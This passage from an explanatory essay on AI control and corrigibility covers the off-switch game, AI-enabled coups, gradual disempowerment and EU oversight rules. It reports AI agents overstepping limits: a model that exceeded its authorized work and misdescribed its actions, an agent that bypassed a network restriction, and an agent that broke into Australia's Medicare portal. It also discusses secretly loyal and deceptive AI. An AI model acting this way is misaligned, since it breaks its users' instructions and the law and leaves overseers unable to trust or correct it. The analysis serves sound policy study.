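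|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.45 |

The first robot should still wait. The second does slightly better by ignoring the human, even though she is no more likely to make a mistake than before. The second robot's confidence is justified in the game, but a real system could be 95% sure and wrong, which is when people would most need the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot will do for any pattern of beliefs and human errors. The robot's choice always depends on only five statistics. A designer can use this result to predict when a robot would defer, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to defer to someone whose judgement is poor.

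A human could also judge perfectly and consider only herself. Suppose the robot's plan is to bury a factory's waste, and the values of +10 and −20 are totals for the factory's owner and her neighbours:

| Case | Chance | Owner | Neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The waste is harmless | 60% | +8 | +2 | +10 |
| The waste is toxic | 40% | +5 | −25 | −20 |

The owner gains in both cases, so she always lets the robot go ahead. Waiting for her decision is therefore worth −2 to everyone together, the same as not asking. A robot that served everyone affected would do better to switch itself off, while one that served only the owner would obey her perfectly and the neighbours would lose 8.8 on average. The off switch works in this example, but the neighbours can't reach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave games with a second human to future work.

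### Why control might come first

A supporter of control can accept the factory example and still put control first. If the neighbours win a court case, the judge can order the owner to stop the robot, but that helps them only if the robot obeys the owner. More generally, people who can still correct their AI systems can repair a biased hiring tool next year, or change their minds about what fairness requires. If they lose control permanently, they can't correct any of their other mistakes. Soares and colleagues thought that failing to produce corrigible agents would be reason enough to give up on a project.

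This is a strong argument about permanent loss of control but a weaker guide to priorities, because something can be necessary for everything else without deserving all of the money. People need air more urgently than food but spend more on food. The argument also assumes that whoever has control will allow later corrections. If the factory's owner also controlled the court, the neighbours might never get one.

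### Control in the wrong hands

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) develop this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed other people's help, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, the officials who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and civil servants, a leader might no longer need their consent. Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers:

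- A head of state or of a company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- Someone involved in building a system could give it a secret loyalty, which it would keep when an army or government adopted it.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Obedient machines make the first danger worse, because an army of corrigible machines would follow a usurper as readily as an elected president if their software recognised him as the person in charge. On this view, if engineers solve the control problem without settling who gives the orders, the danger comes from the machine's owner instead of the machine.

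Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, developers to check them for secret loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most capable systems. An AI system could refuse to plan a coup and still let people switch it off, because refusing to act is different from resisting a command to stop. Similarly, a soldier who will not fire on a crowd but hands over his rifle when an officer asks for it has disobeyed an order without taking power for himself. Requiring that people can stop a system is therefore more neutral than requiring that they can direct it.

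Retraining complicates this, because a corrigible system also lets its programmers change it, and a usurper could order them to remove the refusal. One answer would be to let any of three separate bodies stop the system, but require all three to agree before anyone changes what it refuses to do. If each body had an independent 10% chance of supporting a coup, the chance that all three would support it would be one in 1,000. If one president had appointed all three, the chance could be close to one in ten. The software would be the same in both cases, so the protection would depend on how the country appoints these bodies.

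Technical work on control is still useful. If an AI is secretly loyal to one person or group, everyone else has lost control of it, and investigators would need technical methods to detect that loyalty.

### Losing control while every system obeys

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without a coup or a disobedient AI. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

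Suppose a government raises 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages. It loses money when workers strike, so it has to listen to them. Once AI has replaced most of these workers, taxes on wages bring in only 10% of revenue, and taxes on the companies that run the AI bring in most of the rest. A strike would then cost the government very little, but it would lose a great deal if the companies carried out a threat to move abroad. Political scientists have made similar arguments about states that depend on oil revenue.

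Nobody has to intend this result. A firm that keeps its human staff may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government that slows the change may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the effects to reinforce one another, since economic power can buy political influence, which can then protect the economic power. Even if every AI system in the country stopped on command when tested, nobody could stop them all without serious harm if they ran the hospitals, banks and power stations.

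One objection is that voters could still elect a government that taxed the companies and shared out the money. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would keep their influence if states no longer needed the voters for anything else. The historical evidence is mixed. Many governments support people who will never be able to work, which suggests that institutions also serve people they don't need. But those governments depend on other people who do work, and no modern state has yet functioned with almost no human labour.

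Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts decisive risk, in which an extremely capable system causes a sudden catastrophe, with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and loss of trust, weaken a society until a shock brings it down. Kasirzadeh is concerned with institutions that break, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may keep working well while people lose influence over them.

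Moderate harms could combine to make disasters more likely. Suppose a power cut becomes a disaster only if the backup supply fails, the public ignores official advice, and hospitals are short of staff. If each has an independent 10% chance, one power cut in 1,000 becomes a disaster. If cyberattacks, disinformation and badly planned automation raise each chance to 50%, one in eight does.

If Kasirzadeh is right, researchers can't separate catastrophic risk from social harm by the size of each harm, because some of the smaller harms cause the catastrophe. Her idea is hard to use as a guide to research, though, because almost any harm could contribute to a collapse. Researchers would have to find out which connections are strong.

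### Control through institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of models, agree that control depends on institutions but are much more optimistic about achieving it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people adapted. They distinguish a system's capabilities from its power to affect the world, and think that people can limit that power without fully solving alignment. They propose audits, monitoring, restricted access and circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI, and companies to avoid poorly controlled systems because mistakes are expensive. They also oppose keeping AI in a few hands for the sake of safety, partly because this would concentrate power.

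The philosopher Marcus Arvan also emphasizes institutions, but he starts from a much more pessimistic premise. In the Scientific American opinion piece *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over them, and then lie. The model would behave the same under either rule in every test that researchers run before it gains that power. Arvan concludes that testing can never show a model to be aligned, and that only the kinds of police, military and social practices that people use on one another can keep AI in line.

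His argument shows that tests cannot provide certainty. But every safe lorry crossing is also consistent with the bridge collapsing next Tuesday, and engineers still have good reasons to think some bridges are stronger than others. His own remedy, deterrence, has the same problem, because it works only if a system keeps responding to incentives as it has before.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns institutional control into a legal duty. It requires suppliers to design high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

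- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system uses faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

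Defining a "safe state" requires considering some of the harms that a simple demand for control was supposed to leave out. Cutting the power to a driverless car on a motorway stops it, but may kill the passengers. A designer has to decide which harms matter before deciding how the car should stop. Soares and colleagues assumed for simplicity that programmers could already specify a good shutdown, and admitted that this was unrealistic.

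Article 14 also defines the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so control in this law is a way of protecting people's rights and not a separate goal. But the overseer usually works for the organisation that uses the system, whose interests may differ from those of the people the system affects. An employee who has to review 200 job applications an hour has 18 seconds for each, and may be reluctant to overrule the software if her manager counts how many she finishes. The Act requires organisations to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support, which should help, but it doesn't give applicants the power to stop the system themselves.

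### A model that exceeded its instructions

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond its authorized work without checking back, and did not always describe its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes used outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

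The same model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before a task is complete. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from doing unsafe or unauthorised things. The off-switch game helps explain why these goals conflict. For the robot that was 95% sure, asking a perfect judge raised the expected value from 8.5 to 9.5, so the robot should carry on without asking if the interruption itself reduces the value to the user by more than 1. At 60% confidence, asking is worthwhile unless the reduction is more than 6. An agent that has learned to finish as many jobs as possible may treat every interruption as a large loss, even when it ought to be unsure.

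This is mostly a technical failure. People may disagree about where a task ends, but almost anyone who uses an agent, for good or bad purposes, wants an accurate report of what it did. OpenAI found the problem before release and decided to keep working on the model, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that companies will hold back products they can't control. But OpenAI set the standard and judged the model against it itself. If it had accepted a lower standard, customers might have discovered the problem only when an agent exceeded their instructions.

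An incident with a different OpenAI model that month shows why control includes the people who watch a system. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, a monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A perfectly corrigible agent could also have kept running during those hours, because nobody had yet told it to stop.

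### Who was owed an account?

By then OpenAI was dealing with an older failure in Australia. In June, an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen any patient's records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the government later gave to parliament:

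| Date in Australia (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
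| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers learn of the breach, as does Australia's AI Safety Institute |

The technical failure is fairly clear. The agent entered a system without permission through a flaw in the portal, and neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed at the time. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

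Most of the political anger was about the delay. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to establish more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also said that staff "were thinking about this as a technical situation", so they wrote to their technical counterparts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. That was a sensible way to get the flaw closed. But an email to a security inbox could not provide the explanation owed to ministers, who had to answer to parliament for a foreign company's agent entering a government system, or to patients, who had reason to ask whether the agent had seen their records.

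Australian officials took a similar view of the breach at first. Services Australia rated its impact as "low", which fairly described the data involved. Its security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. A member of the minister's staff suggested informing the AI Safety Institute because "we will get asked when they were advised". Nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the message to the prime minister's office, so the company was responsible for most of the delay but not all of it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public later that month.

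The two failures need different remedies, because prompt notification would not have kept the agent out of the portal and better monitoring would not have established whom to inform. But the delay also affected security. For at least 34 days after OpenAI documented the breach, until Services Australia took the portal offline, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. Telling the right people is therefore part of keeping systems safe, as well as something the company owed them.

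OpenAI has since tried to deal with both problems. It now monitors training runs in real time and says it will notify those affected before it fully understands an incident. KBC reports that when the company found another breach, of a system in New South Wales, it told the state government within 48 hours. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age.

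It is less clear who should answer for the Medicare breach in court. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that nobody has established whether the breach violated Australian law. The federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A review by government agencies suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. A court could then hold the company responsible without deciding whether the model, or anyone at the company, had intended the break-in.

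The parliamentary inquiry focused on getting companies to disclose information sooner. On 12 October it advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In November the government announced a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly, including incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

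Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary of the inquiry's final report, explains that these evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a company's systems. It also says that regulators could not penalise a company on the basis of certain mandatory reports about possible unauthorised activity, but could investigate independently and punish the company for what they found. This limit should make companies more willing to report early. But if investigators can't find separate evidence, the public could get a full explanation of a breach without anyone being penalised for it.
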